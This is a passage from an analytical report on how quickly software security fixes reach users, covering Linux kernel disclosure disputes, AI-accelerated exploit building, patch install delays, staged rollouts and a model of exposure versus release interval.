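The distributions had no sign that the fix was urgent. The kernel was getting 13 CVEs a day, so Copy Fail was one of about 90 that week. On oss-security, somebody asked whether the people who found the flaw had shown the kernel security team how severe it was. Kroah-Hartman replied that he didn't remember, because he had seen hundreds if not thousands of reports since, and that the team would not have told anyone anyway. The kernel's rules leave it to the finder to warn distributions.

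Copy Fail supports both sides of the 2022 debate. Users who installed every new kernel had the fix before the exploit came out, as the kernel developers promise. But a week's private notice to distributions at the start of April would probably have protected many more people. Mainline receives more than 200 changes a day, by Shehada and Qian's count, and the fix was such a small part of that work that its own maintainers forgot about it.

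### Dirty Frag: a fix that an outsider noticed

Security researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw on the day Copy Fail came out that its fix was not enough. On 29 and 30 April he privately reported two related flaws, together known as Dirty Frag, and posted fixes on the public mailing list where developers review changes to Linux's networking code (Help Net Security). The fixes did not mention how serious the flaws were. The networking developers added one of the fixes to their public code on 5 May.

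On 7 May Kim sent the details and an exploit to linux-distros. According to a copy of Kim's timeline that Sunspear (2026) posted to a forum, the embargo was to last five days, but Kim would publish everything if an outsider published an exploit first. An outsider did so the same day. The distributions agreed that the embargo was over, and Kim released the full account five days early.

Some people assumed that a member of the private list had leaked the flaw. The outsider, who uses the name SiCk, denied this on oss-security that evening. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026), SiCk wrote that Brad Spengler, a Linux security specialist, had publicly compared the new fix to Copy Fail. SiCk then read the fix, recognised the flaw and built an attack, without contact with the people under embargo. Sam James (2026), a developer of the Gentoo distribution, thanked SiCk for correcting the record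 and remarked on how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

SiCk didn't mention using AI and had two unusual hints. Copy Fail had shown what this kind of flaw looked like, and Spengler had pointed to the fix. Dirty Frag is therefore weak evidence about AI. It is better evidence that an embargo can't hold after a quiet public fix when people are already looking for similar flaws. The embargo failed two days after the fix landed and about a week after outsiders could first read it.

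The stable maintainers responded quickly, and on 8 May Kroah-Hartman released version 7.0.5, which added nine lines and removed three, according to the announcement on the Linux kernel mailing list. Three long-term support branches got the same fix. It closed only one of the two flaws, as the Linux news site LWN reported in *Four stable kernels with partial fixes for Dirty Frag*. The next release, 7.0.6, fixed the other.

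Some distributions were faster. It's FOSS reports that Fedora skipped 7.0.5 because it had already added the fix to its own build of 7.0.4, and that Fedora and Pop!_OS, a distribution based on Ubuntu, released Dirty Frag updates before 7.0.6 existed. A distribution that copies selected fixes can ship one before the official release includes it if it knows which fix matters, but nobody had told the distributions that the Copy Fail fix mattered.

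The quick fix of 5 May may have exposed another flaw, Fragnesia, which came to light about a week later. Schaumann (2026) quotes a message in which Kim wrote that the fix had done this accidentally. By this account, the flaw was exploitable for about nine days. If Kim is right, people who installed 7.0.5 on the first day replaced a flaw that had a public exploit with one that nobody had announced. They were still better off, but this shows why distributions want time to test, even if ordinary testing might not have caught this flaw.

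### Kaufman's two cultures

Jeff Kaufman wrote about Dirty Frag the day after the embargo collapsed. Kaufman's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) distinguishes two ways of handling flaws, which Kim had tried to combine. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and allows a set time for a fix, often 90 days. In the "bugs are bugs" culture, common among Linux developers, people fix all bugs in the open as fast as possible and draw no attention to the dangerous ones.

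Kaufman argues that AI undermines both quiet fixes and long embargoes. Quiet fixes are easier to find because a model can read every change cheaply, and more of the changes now concern security. Long embargoes are riskier because many groups are searching the same code with similar tools. Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported one of the Dirty Frag flaws nine hours after Kim did. An embargo can also make a flaw seem less urgent and limit who can work on it.

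To test the first claim, Kaufman gave the fix to three AI models and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three classified it as one when given the complete change, including its message. Given only the code, one classified it as definitely a security patch, one as probably, and one as probably not. Kaufman notes that he ran each test once and had no control group, so the test doesn't measure how many ordinary changes the models would also flag. The results are consistent with the larger K-REPRO experiment, in which removing the message made attacks harder but far from impossible.

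There is stronger evidence that different people find the same flaws. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Vaughan-Nichols that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. Some of those reports concern flaws that developers had already fixed. The people who sent them were trying to help, but an attacker with the same tools can find the same flaws and not report them.

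Kaufman proposes very short embargoes that get shorter over time as AI also speeds up the defenders. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that an attacker finds the embargoed flaw. The chance that an attacker finds it before the embargo ends is then about 10% for a five-day embargo and about 84% for a 90-day one. The short embargo is better if distributions can build and test an update in five days. If they need ten, they will rush the release or miss the date, which is what the linux-distros member feared.

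### Flaws found with AI count as public

Some maintainers had begun to doubt embargoes before Dirty Frag. On 28 April Jeremy Stanley, who works on the OpenStack cloud software, started a discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). He was tempted to assume that if a researcher had found a flaw with a language model, others could easily find it too, and to stop handling such flaws in secret.

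The documentation for Linux 7.1 says that anyone who uses AI to find a bug "must treat it as public", because several researchers tend to report the same one, often on the same day. The finder should report the bug on a public list but leave out the reproducer, the kernel developers' name for a proof of concept, and send it privately if a maintainer asks. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, proposed this wording on the Linux kernel mailing list on 8 May 2026.

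Torvalds explained the change when he announced a test version of Linux 7.1, writing that AI reports had made the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" (GamingOnLinux, *Linux head says AI tools are great*, 2026). People spent their time forwarding reports or replying that somebody had fixed the bug a month ago. Secrecy led to more duplicate reports because senders couldn't see one another's. At a conference the same month, he said that a blog post on the implications of one recent fix had appeared within three hours.

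The rule should get fixes written sooner, because more people can see the problem and nobody wastes time on duplicates. It also exposes users earlier, because an attacker can start from the public report before a fix exists, and that extra time adds to the patch gap. Keeping the reproducer private may not slow a capable attacker much, since K-REPRO's agent often succeeded without one, though it had the fix to work from.

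The rule treats flaws found with AI as publicly known, and the kernel team releases fixes for publicly known flaws immediately. These flaws therefore get no embargo, and distributions get no advance notice of them, although the embargo limits of 7 and 14 days still stand. If AI finds most flaws, the private lists will cover only the small number that remain. Coopersmith (2026) noted on oss-security that the makers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, programs that look up internet addresses, seemed to be coming to a similar view as they also received large numbers of reports.

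Kroah-Hartman was less alarmed than Torvalds. He told Vaughan-Nichols that the recent flaws were "very minor", because few systems still have users their owners don't trust, and that he saw no real rise in the number of bug fixes. His point about untrusted users is fair for a company's own server, where an attacker first needs an account. It is less reassuring for phones, where every app is in effect an untrusted user, and Shehada and Qian's exploits all started from an ordinary app.

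### Would faster stable releases help?

After the events of April and May, Artem Tashkinov proposed that maintainers stop issuing numbered releases of the stable branches and instead publish each fix as soon as it passed automatic tests. They would also publish a snapshot about every 48 hours for anyone who needed a specific version.

Kroah-Hartman saw nothing to gain. He replied on 24 May that the stable branches were already a continuous stream of public fixes and that the weekly release only marked a point in it. Distributions could take fixes from the queue at any time, and an extra release took him "just a minute".

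Making a release may take a minute, but testing it takes much longer. Tso (2026), who maintains the widely used ext4 file system, answered that many maintainers had no time to test the stable queue and that quality was already suffering at the weekly pace. He had seen test runs crash the 6.1 and 6.6 LTS kernels. He needed several days to find the cause of one crash and hadn't had time to look into the other. Within a year, companies had withdrawn all the engineers they used to lend to maintain another file system, XFS, in the stable branches. According to an LWN comment by rolexhamster (2026), Sasha Levin, who shares the stable work with Kroah-Hartman, said in March that a faulty release was his own mistake, which happened because he still did many of the steps by hand.

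Making stable releases every 48 hours would also save little time, because for most Linux users the long delay starts after the stable release. The shorter interval would cut the average wait for a stable release from three and a half days to one. But the fix for Copy Fail was public for 28 days while the major distributions had no update ready, and fixes took about half a year to reach Pixel phones.

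Distributions could shorten that delay by using the attackers' methods to pick out urgent fixes. Shehada and Qian suggest that maintainers run the same automated tests to quickly find which Linux flaws affect Android. K-REPRO cost about $4 per attempt, so one attempt on each of 13 new CVEs a day would cost a distribution around $50 daily. A crash would be a good reason to ship a fix at once, but K-REPRO misses many exploitable flaws, so the lack of a crash would not be a reason to wait.

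## How long do people take to install updates, and why do some wait on purpose?

Linux fixes can take months to become installable updates. The install lag starts after that, and may last a few hours for a browser that its owner restarts every evening, or forever for a machine that nobody maintains. Some of this delay is neglect, but many companies wait on purpose because a bad update can stop their work as completely as an attack can.

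### Browsers that update themselves

Browsers send their version number to every website they visit. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009) used this in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* to compare four browsers with different update methods. They counted versions in anonymised logs from Google's servers for 21 days after each new release.

| Browser | How it updated in 2009 | Users with the newest version after 21 days |
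|---|---|---|
| Chrome | In the background, without asking | 97% |
| Firefox | Downloaded the update, then asked the user | 85% |
| Safari | Through Apple's separate update program | 53% |
| Opera | The user reinstalled the whole browser | 24% |

The figures slightly overstate how many users of all four browsers were up to date. *New Browser Security Paper* (Frei, 2009) explains that they compare users only within the same major version, which leaves out anyone on an older one. Browsers that people rarely open also rarely appear in the logs. Chrome was less than a year old, and its users probably cared more than most about having the newest software. But these problems can't explain a gap between 97% and 24%, and the share of users with the update was higher for browsers that required less work to update.

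But automatic updating doesn't reach every copy of a flaw. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues followed 1,593 flaws in 10 programs, including browsers and document readers, on 8.4 million computers over five years. Eighty of the flaws were in code that two of the programs shared, and the fixes for the two programs came out up to 118 days apart, with a median gap of 11 days.

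Suppose Ana's scanner came with its own photo program, which uses the same caption code as her photo viewer. She updates the viewer and never opens the scanner's program, so she thinks she is safe. Nappa and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes start that program and exploit the flaw in it.

The study also found that programs with automatic updates were fixed sooner, as were security analysts' computers. Even so, for the median flaw, at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the fix when an exploit came out, and at that time most exploits took an expert weeks to write.

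### Companies that take half a year

Companies employ people to install updates, and they fix flaws somewhat faster than households do. *Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019) found this in nearly three years of data on 28,000 companies and other organisations, which owned 82 million desktop and laptop computers. These organisations still needed more than six months on average to fix flaws in 12 common desktop programs on 90% of their computers. They fixed server software even more slowly.

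Slides in Cyberwatching.eu's *Why are systems (still) not updated after all these attacks* break down similar data by industry. Consumer finance companies took 52 days to fix half their machines and 152 days to fix 90%. Gas utilities took 68 days and 197 days. Both took about three times as long to reach 90% as to reach half, which is roughly what would happen if a company fixed half of its remaining machines every two months.

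The differences between individual companies were much larger. Among those with more than 1,000 computers, the ten fastest fixed 90% of them in under 10 days, while the ten slowest took around 500 days. Most of the fastest were in finance and insurance, but the fastest of all was a hotel, restaurant or leisure company, and the slowest was in capital markets. A company's habits seem to matter more than its line of business. A software maker with both fast and slow customers can't choose a release interval that suits them all.

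### The machine in the cupboard

Recent figures seem to conflict. Verizon's 2026 report put the median time to fully patch a flaw at 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of nine days. Abbasi works for Qualys, a security company that contributed data to Verizon's report. Both figures cover flaws in CISA's catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used.

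The figures probably differ because Verizon counts the days until an organisation has fixed the flaw on all its machines, while Qualys counts each machine separately. Suppose a company has ten computers with the photo viewer. Nine of them install the fix on days 1 to 9, one a day. The tenth is in a cupboard until day 43, when somebody needs it and it installs the fix. The median time per computer is five and a half days, but the company takes 43 days to fix them all.

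If the tenth computer stays in the cupboard and is never updated, it has no installation date and drops out of the calculation. The mean then falls from 8.8 days to five, and the median for the other nine is also five days. An average of completed installations therefore leaves out the computers that matter most to a late attacker, which are the ones still without the update.

Qualys also publishes a better measure, the share of cases still open after each week, where a case is one flaw on one machine. In 2025, 35% were still open 28 days after the flaw entered the catalogue, up from 27% in 2024. Abbasi expects about 9%, or 47 million cases, to remain open for some time under present methods. If 9% of a company's machines lacked a fix, an attacker who tried 20 of them at random would find at least one vulnerable machine about 85% of the time.

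Organisations have more cases to deal with, but they haven't become lazier. The number of cases rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, though wider scanning may explain some of that growth. Abbasi's totals show that about 45% of cases were still open on day 28 at the start of the period, so organisations are faster now than they were then, but have lost some of the improvement they had made since. Verizon's researchers wrote that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time".

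According to Abbasi, Verizon suggests that the data may show a natural limit on how fast any process can go when people must judge, schedule and approve each update. Qualys sells software that automates this work, so it gains from that conclusion. But the conclusion is consistent with the browser figures, which came from a very different source.

### Windows two weeks after release

In November 2026 Microsoft said that fewer than half of the company devices it sampled had installed a security update within two weeks of its release, according to IT之家's *微软回应称Win11安全未恶化，只是AI找出了更多漏洞* (2026) and Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026). Microsoft was answering worries that Windows had become less secure, so it had a reason to draw attention to slow customers, and IT之家 doesn't give the size of the sample. The figure is still believable, because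 many companies plan to take that long. *Protect your estate* (AriaUpdated, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog for administrators, says that organisations have often allowed 14 or 28 days to update all their machines.

Microsoft now tells companies to take three days to install an update. A device that still lacks the update after seven days counts as "critical" in Microsoft's reports. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026), Microsoft recommends that companies hold an update back for less than three days, then give users at most one day to install it and at most two more before a forced restart. If these periods follow one another, every machine that is switched on should be running the update within six days.

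Windows Autopatch, which installs updates for companies, is slower than that but much faster than the sampled companies. It takes about seven days to reach 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11. Microsoft releases the same update to everyone on the same day, so the difference between Autopatch and the sample comes mostly from settings and companies' willingness to update quickly.

Much of the remaining delay comes from waiting for a restart. Tulip (2026), in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*, writes that administrators typically give users three to five days before forcing one. Microsoft asked four companies, with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each, about switching to hotpatches, which need no restart. All four said they updated 90% of their devices in half the time, without changing any other setting. The sample is small and Microsoft chose it, but the result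 suggests that waiting for restarts had accounted for about half the time these companies took to reach 90%.

### Do frequent releases slow people down?

These studies compared products, companies and years rather than testing different release intervals, so the effect of more frequent releases has to be inferred from how people install updates. That effect differs between automatic and manual updating.

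If updates download automatically, the time between releases hardly changes how long people take to install them. If Ana restarts her viewer every ten days, a downloaded update waits just as long whether the maker releases weekly or monthly, and one restart gives her the newest version no matter how many she has missed.

More frequent releases do change how often she sees a notice asking her to restart. An update is waiting about 17% of the time with monthly releases, 65% with weekly releases, and more than 80% with two releases a week. People stop noticing a message that is nearly always there. This is one form of update fatigue, the tendency to put off updates because there are so many of them. A software maker can avoid most of this by restarting the program when nobody is using it. Chrome's work on replacing parts of the running browser would also help.

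Forced restarts are a bigger nuisance. If each one takes ten minutes, an office worker loses two hours a year to monthly updates and nearly nine hours to weekly ones. Administrators who hear complaints will probably allow more time before the restart, which delays installation for everyone in the company.

A company that needs two weeks to test and manually install each update can keep up with monthly releases but can't install every weekly one. If each release contains all the earlier fixes, as Windows and browser updates do, the company can install every fourth weekly release and be no worse off than on a monthly schedule. Weekly releases become a problem when they aren't cumulative, or when a rule requires staff to process each one. Microsoft's customers were in roughly that position before it began releasing fixes monthly.

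People also remember bad updates. In a comment on Tulip's post, an administrator reported that hotpatching failed immediately on one model of Panasonic laptop and that Windows suggested a reinstallation. An administrator with that experience will test the next update more carefully, and that caution may be justified.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The strongest reason to wait is that the update itself may do damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Falcon, its program that watches companies' computers for attacks. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, and airlines, hospitals and banks had to stop work. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes.

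The mistake resembled the one in the photo viewer. The new file made Falcon try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Falcon did not check the list's length first. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. Many machines crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file, so technicians often had to delete the bad file by hand on each one.

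Some customers had chosen to stay a version behind so that others would run into any problems first. Their machines crashed too, because the setting applied to new versions of the program but not to the files it uses to recognize attacks. CrowdStrike sent those files to all customers at once, since a description of a new attack is most useful in the first hours. It now releases them in stages and lets customers decide when to install them.

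The case is a much better argument for sending every update, however urgent, to a few machines first than for releasing less often. A monthly file with the same mistake would have crashed the same machines. Because the file crashed nearly every Windows machine that loaded it, sending it to a few hundred first would have revealed the fault within minutes.

### A few machines first

Companies usually call the groups in a staged rollout "rings". Microsoft's own security software, Defender, uses drivers that run as deep inside Windows as Falcon does. Microsoft says these drivers spend weeks in testing and then move from one ring to the next, starting inside the company. Engineers watch for crashes, slower performance and battery drain at each stage.

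Small rings usually miss rare faults. If an update breaks one machine in 1,000, a ring of 100 machines has only about a 10% chance of showing the fault. To be 95% sure of seeing it, the ring needs about 3,000 machines. A company with 500 computers therefore can't reliably find rare faults by testing on its own machines, however long it waits, and waiting helps only because other people run into them first.

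A maker with a billion users can do much better. One percent of them is 10 million people, and a fault that affects one machine in 100,000 would produce about 100 crashes in that group. Automatic crash reports would show it quickly, but they would miss a fault that quietly damages files, one that appears only after a month of use, or one in a medical program that nobody in the first group runs.

The first ring should also include machines from different manufacturers, because some faults affect only one manufacturer's hardware. In July 2026 some Dell computers had to wait for that month's Windows update, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft's latest Patch Tuesday fixes 570 security bugs* (2026). Withholding an update from one model protects everyone else sooner but leaves that model's owners unprotected for longer.

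A staged rollout leaves the last group exposed until the rollout ends. An attacker can be in the first group, or get the files from someone who is, and immediately compare them with the old version. The table shows three hypothetical schedules and how long the average machine waits for the update under each.

| Schedule | 1% | 10% | 50% | Everyone | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Day 0 | Day 2 | Day 4 | Day 7 | 5.3 days |
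| Three days | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | 2.4 days |
| One day | Hour 0 | Hour 6 | Hour 12 | Hour 24 | 17 hours |

A machine in the last group can't get the update until its turn comes, so this delay is a release wait, even for a closed-source program. The company's own rings and the user's restart then add to the delay. If the maker takes a week, the company three days and the user two, the last machines are protected on day 12. The one-day schedule is still long enough to reveal any fault as obvious as CrowdStrike's, which is probably enough for an urgent fix.

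### Waiting a week for other people's code

Software developers have a different reason to wait, which is that a new version may be malicious. A modern program contains hundreds of packages, ready-made components that other people publish online, and developers' tools often fetch the newest version of each automatically. An attacker who takes over a publisher's account can send a malicious version to thousands of developers within minutes.

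In September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of chalk, debug and 16 other JavaScript packages after the packages' publisher fell for a fake email. Together the packages had more than two billion downloads a week. Other people noticed the malicious versions and got them removed in about two hours.

Attacks like this one led developers to adopt cooldowns, which make their tools ignore any new version until it is a set number of days old. Even a one-day cooldown would have protected them from the September attack. Several programs that fetch packages now have a cooldown setting.

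Even if everybody waits, malicious versions can be found, because security companies scan new packages as soon as they appear. The more serious weakness of waiting is that an attacker can keep malicious code hidden until the wait is over. In 2024 somebody who had spent about two years earning the trust of the developer of xz, a compression tool on most Linux systems, hid a way in for attackers in a new version. About five weeks passed before an engineer noticed it, so a one-week cooldown would have been useless. Most Linux users were protected because their distributions hadn't yet adopted the new version.

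Cooldowns also delay security fixes. The wave of attacks on Log4Shell began within minutes of its disclosure, and a developer with a seven-day cooldown would have kept the flaw for a week. The usual solution is to exempt security updates. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to developers, applies its cooldown only to ordinary updates.

The exception works only when the tool can detect that a release contains a security fix. Many security fixes in Java libraries are unannounced, so a tool would probably treat them as ordinary updates. Publishers who hide their fixes now do more harm than before, because their most careful users wait to install updates.

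### What a month's delay costs

A company deciding whether to wait has to weigh the risk of a bad update against the risk of an attack. *Software Updates Strategies a Quantitative Evaluation against Advanced Persistent Threats* estimates the risk of an attack from 350 campaigns by well-funded, often state-backed hackers between 2008 and 2020. Most of the campaigns used flaws that were already public. A company that waited one month to update had 4.9 times the odds of being compromised as one that updated immediately, and a company that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds.

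These odds can be converted to probabilities. Even a company that updated immediately would have been compromised by between 14% and 33% of the attacks aimed at it, because some used zero-days or came too soon for the update to help. If the same odds ratios hold across that range, a one-month delay raises that share to between 44% and 71%, and a three-month delay raises it to between 60% and 82%.

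The study also found that a company that installed only the versions fixing publicly known flaws would have made 12% of all possible updates and had about the same odds of compromise as a company that installed every update.

That result is harder to use in 2026 because it depends on knowing which versions fix a flaw, and almost every Chrome version now does. The attackers in the study also worked at human speed. Now that a model can build a Windows exploit in hours, the first week of waiting is probably riskier than it was then, though nobody has repeated the study with recent attacks. Dumitraș (2015), who worked with Nappa on the study of 8.4 million computers, described a "subtle conflict" between reliability and security, because an updating system has to shorten the time people are exposed without breaking the other programs they use.

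### Machines that can seldom stop

Some machines need security fixes but are very hard to update quickly. A hospital scanner may run for 15 years, long after free fixes end for its version of Windows. Its manufacturer may have to test every change before the hospital can install it, because a fault could hurt a patient. A chemical plant may stop its controllers for maintenance only once a year, and restarting one at any other time could cost more than most attacks would.

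The release interval makes almost no difference to a machine that can be updated only when the plant stops. If the plant stops once a year, a fix waits about six months on average for the next stop. Changing from monthly to weekly releases would shorten the total wait by less than two weeks. The plant gains more from a maker that supports old versions for many years, and from updates that contain only security fixes, which leave engineers less to check during the few days when the machines are off.

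Owners can also protect these machines without updating them, by putting them on a separate network that an infected office laptop can't reach and by blocking the kinds of traffic an attack would need. This works less well when a supplier has to connect from outside to maintain the machines.

Old equipment isn't always the main problem. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the organisations that run England's public hospitals in 2017. Most of the infected machines were ordinary computers running a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, and the fix was already available. Microsoft's *Deploy Windows 11 updates to counter AI-discovered threats* limits its new three-day advice to devices whose owners can tolerate a tighter schedule. A hospital that sorts its machines this way will usually find that only a small minority are scanners and that it can safely put reception computers on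 the fast schedule.

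## When does a shorter interval reduce exposure?

A software maker can't decide how quickly its customers install updates, but it can estimate how much a shorter release interval would reduce their exposure. The reduction depends on the current interval, the install lag, the time to exploit, and whether outsiders can read a fix before it ships.

### The average exposure per fix

Call the release interval *T*, the install lag *L* and the time to exploit *W*, all in days. For an open-source program, *W* starts when the fix lands in the public code. Developers finish the fix at a random moment in the interval, so it waits between 0 and *T* days for the next release, and the user runs it *L* days after that. The user's exposure is the part of the patch gap in which an attacker could already have an exploit:

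exposure = release wait + *L* − *W*, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose the install lag is 7 days, about what Windows Autopatch needs to reach 90% of devices, and a release ships every 28 days, as Chrome and Firefox major versions did until September 2026. If an exploit takes 30 days, a fix that has just missed a release reaches the user on day 35, and the attacker has 5 days to use the flaw. A fix that waits less than 23 days for its release reaches the user before an exploit exists. Only fixes from the first 5 days after a release leave users exposed, for 2.5 days on average. The average over all fixes is 0.45 days.

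Now suppose the exploit takes half a day, GLM-5.3's fastest time for attacking the complete Firefox browser. Every fix then leaves the user exposed. The average wait for a release is 14 days, so the average exposure is 14 + 7 − 0.5 = 20.5 days.

| Release interval | Exploit takes 30 days | Exploit takes 14 days | Exploit takes half a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 0.45 days | 7.9 days | 20.5 days |
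| 14 days | 0 | 1.75 days | 13.5 days |
| 7 days | 0 | 0 | 10 days |
| 3.5 days | 0 | 0 | 8.25 days |

When exploits took a month, the release interval hardly mattered. When they took two weeks, as the public exploit for Citrix Bleed did, weekly releases would have removed all exposure. When exploits take half a day, weekly releases shorten exposure by 10.5 days per fix compared with monthly ones, but still leave users exposed for 10 days.

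The saving from more frequent releases stops growing once exploits take no longer than the install lag. With a 7-day lag, going from monthly to weekly releases saves 10.5 days whether an exploit takes a week or an hour. Faster exploits then add exposure that no release schedule can remove. A half-day exploit leaves 6.5 days of exposure even if the maker releases every fix as soon as it is ready.

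At this speed, cutting the interval by a day saves half a day of exposure, and cutting the install lag by a day saves a whole day.

Shorter intervals therefore help most when users install updates quickly. For someone who installs each update half a day after release, weekly releases cut the exposure from 14 days to 3.5, or by 75%. For an organisation that takes 43 days, Verizon's median for fully patching a flaw, weekly releases cut it from 56.5 days to 46, or by 19%.

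### A fix that stays private until release

If the code is closed, or the maker of an open-source program keeps each fix private until it ships, the exposure to attackers who read fixes is 6.5 days at any release interval. The remaining risk is that someone else finds the flaw while the finished fix waits for release.

Suppose there is a small chance *r* each day that an attacker discovers the flaw independently, and that building an exploit then takes as long as it would from the fix. If the fix waits 10 days for release, the chance of a discovery during the wait is about 10*r*. On average, the discovery comes halfway through the wait and gives the attacker about five extra days. For a release interval of *T* days, the extra exposure averaged over all possible waits is about *rT*²/6 days. A four-week interval therefore has 16 times the extra exposure of a weekly one, because fixes wait four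 times as long and each discovery gives the attacker a head start four times as long.

| Daily chance of discovery | Extra exposure, 28-day interval | Extra exposure, 7-day interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016% | 0.02 days | Under 0.01 days |
| 0.22% | 0.29 days | 0.02 days |
| 1% | 1.2 days | 0.08 days |
| 3.3% | 3.5 days | 0.26 days |

The last row is slightly below what the short formula gives, because a second discovery of the same flaw adds nothing.

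At the same release interval, keeping a fix private is always at least as good for users as publishing it early, because publication reveals the flaw to every attacker on the first day. Private fixes can leave users more exposed only if secrecy makes releases slower. Private monthly releases give 6.5 days of exposure, plus the exposure from flaws that attackers discover before the release, while public weekly releases give 10 days. The two are equal when attackers discover 3.3% of the waiting flaws each day, or a third of them within about 12 days.

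When attackers are already using a flaw, secrecy does not help, and going from monthly to weekly releases cuts exposure by 10.5 days whether the code is open or closed. If one fix in a hundred closes such a flaw, these fixes add about 0.1 days to the average reduction per fix.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The lowest rate in the table corresponds to 5.7% a year, a figure from the research institute RAND. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* studied 207 exploits, and the flaws they used, which a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws the group held in a typical year, and 0.87% in a typical 90 days. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years.

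The flaws in the group's collection may have been unusually hard to find, and Ablon says the results apply only to similar collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public but could not count the times another secretive group found one and did not disclose it.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports much higher rates among more than 4,300 flaws. Between 15% and 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The rate for Chrome was 12.57% within 60 days, or about 0.22% a day. For Android it was 13.9% within 60 days, 20% within 90 and just over 21% within 120, so most second discoveries came early. This makes it riskier to hold a finished fix for a later release, because somebody has usually just found the flaw, and whatever led them to it may lead others there too.

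Both studies are older than the AI tools that now find many flaws. Maintainers report far more duplicates than they used to:

- Willy Tarreau, whom Willison (2026) quotes, said in April 2026 that the Linux security list was getting 5 to 10 reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Duplicates had become a daily event.
- Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, a company that sells a Linux distribution, wrote that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaw while it was still under embargo.
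- Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing program Samba, wrote in the discussion that Stanley had started that maybe a third of Samba's valid security bugs now arrive more than once.

Google has changed its rewards for outside researchers to steer them towards flaws that its own tools miss.

The daily rate depends on how quickly duplicates arrive. If a third of reports are duplicates, the rate is about 1.4% a day if the second report of a Samba flaw usually comes within a month, and about 0.45% if it takes three months. The average rate is therefore probably still below the 3.3% at which private monthly releases lose their advantage over public weekly ones. However, these reports come from people trying to help, and nobody knows how many attackers find the same flaws and say nothing.

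However, the average combines flaws that differ greatly in how likely AI models are to find them. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had AI agents search 20 programs for bugs and compared the results with what the maintainers later fixed. When a model searched the same code repeatedly, 57% to 63% of what one run found turned up in another run. They also ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times. Of the bugs maintainers fixed, other models found 87% of those that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that every run had missed. These were ordinary bugs in languages that rule out memory errors like the photo viewer's, so the percentages may differ for security flaws.

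Different models also seem to find and miss the same security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight agents on code changes that introduced a flaw. The best four each found about three in four flaws, but all eight missed the same 23, far more than if their mistakes had been independent. If one good model finds a flaw easily, an attacker's model probably will too, while a flaw that several models have missed may stay hidden for a long time.

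Rediscovery is less reliable when the attacker's model is weaker than the finder's. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) pointed three models at the files containing six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos work. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Stronger models have come out since the test appeared in May, but it shows that a lead in model capability can also keep a flaw secret for a while.

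Most of the waiting happens before a fix exists. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). If attackers discover 1% of waiting flaws a day, they will find 59% of those that wait three months for a developer to fix them and about 13% of those that wait two weeks for a release. Weekly releases do not shorten the three-month wait. In September Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 findings that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them, compared with 202 marked as fixed. Garrity works for a company that sells data on flaws, but the count uses Anthropic's own records.

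These results suggest that a software maker should decide how long to hold a fix based on how the flaw was found. If an AI tool found the flaw without much effort, the fix should go out in a special release, or at least in the next planned one. The fix for a flaw that took a specialist months to find can more safely wait for a batch. Bagnall adds that AI also makes it easier to build an exploit from a patch, so it matters more that everyone can install either kind of fix as soon as it is published.

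### When one flaw is enough

Average exposure per fix counts each flaw separately. But an attacker needs only one usable flaw to get into a particular machine, so the share of days on which the machine has at least one also matters.

For closed code, more frequent releases can increase the share of time a user is exposed. If a user installs each release after 7 days and attackers need half a day to build an exploit, the user is exposed for 6.5 days after each release that contains an exploitable fix. If every release contains one, the user is exposed 23% of the time with monthly releases (6.5 days in 28) and 93% of the time with weekly releases (6.5 days in 7). With weekly releases, each flaw is open for just as long and fewer are open at once, but at least one is open almost all the time.

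For open code, shortening the release interval reduces the share of time users are exposed, though not by much if exploitable fixes are frequent. Suppose these fixes land at random, about one a week, roughly the rate at which Mythos Preview exploited the Firefox fixes from February and March. A user who installs each release 7 days after it comes out is then exposed 90% of the time with monthly releases, 75% with weekly releases and 69% with two releases a week. At one exploitable fix a day, the user is exposed more than 99.9% of the time on all three schedules.

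A shorter install lag reduces exposure for both closed and open code. If the user installs each update within a day, weekly releases of closed code leave them exposed 7% of the time instead of 93%. For open code with one exploitable fix a week, exposure falls from 75% of the time to 41%.

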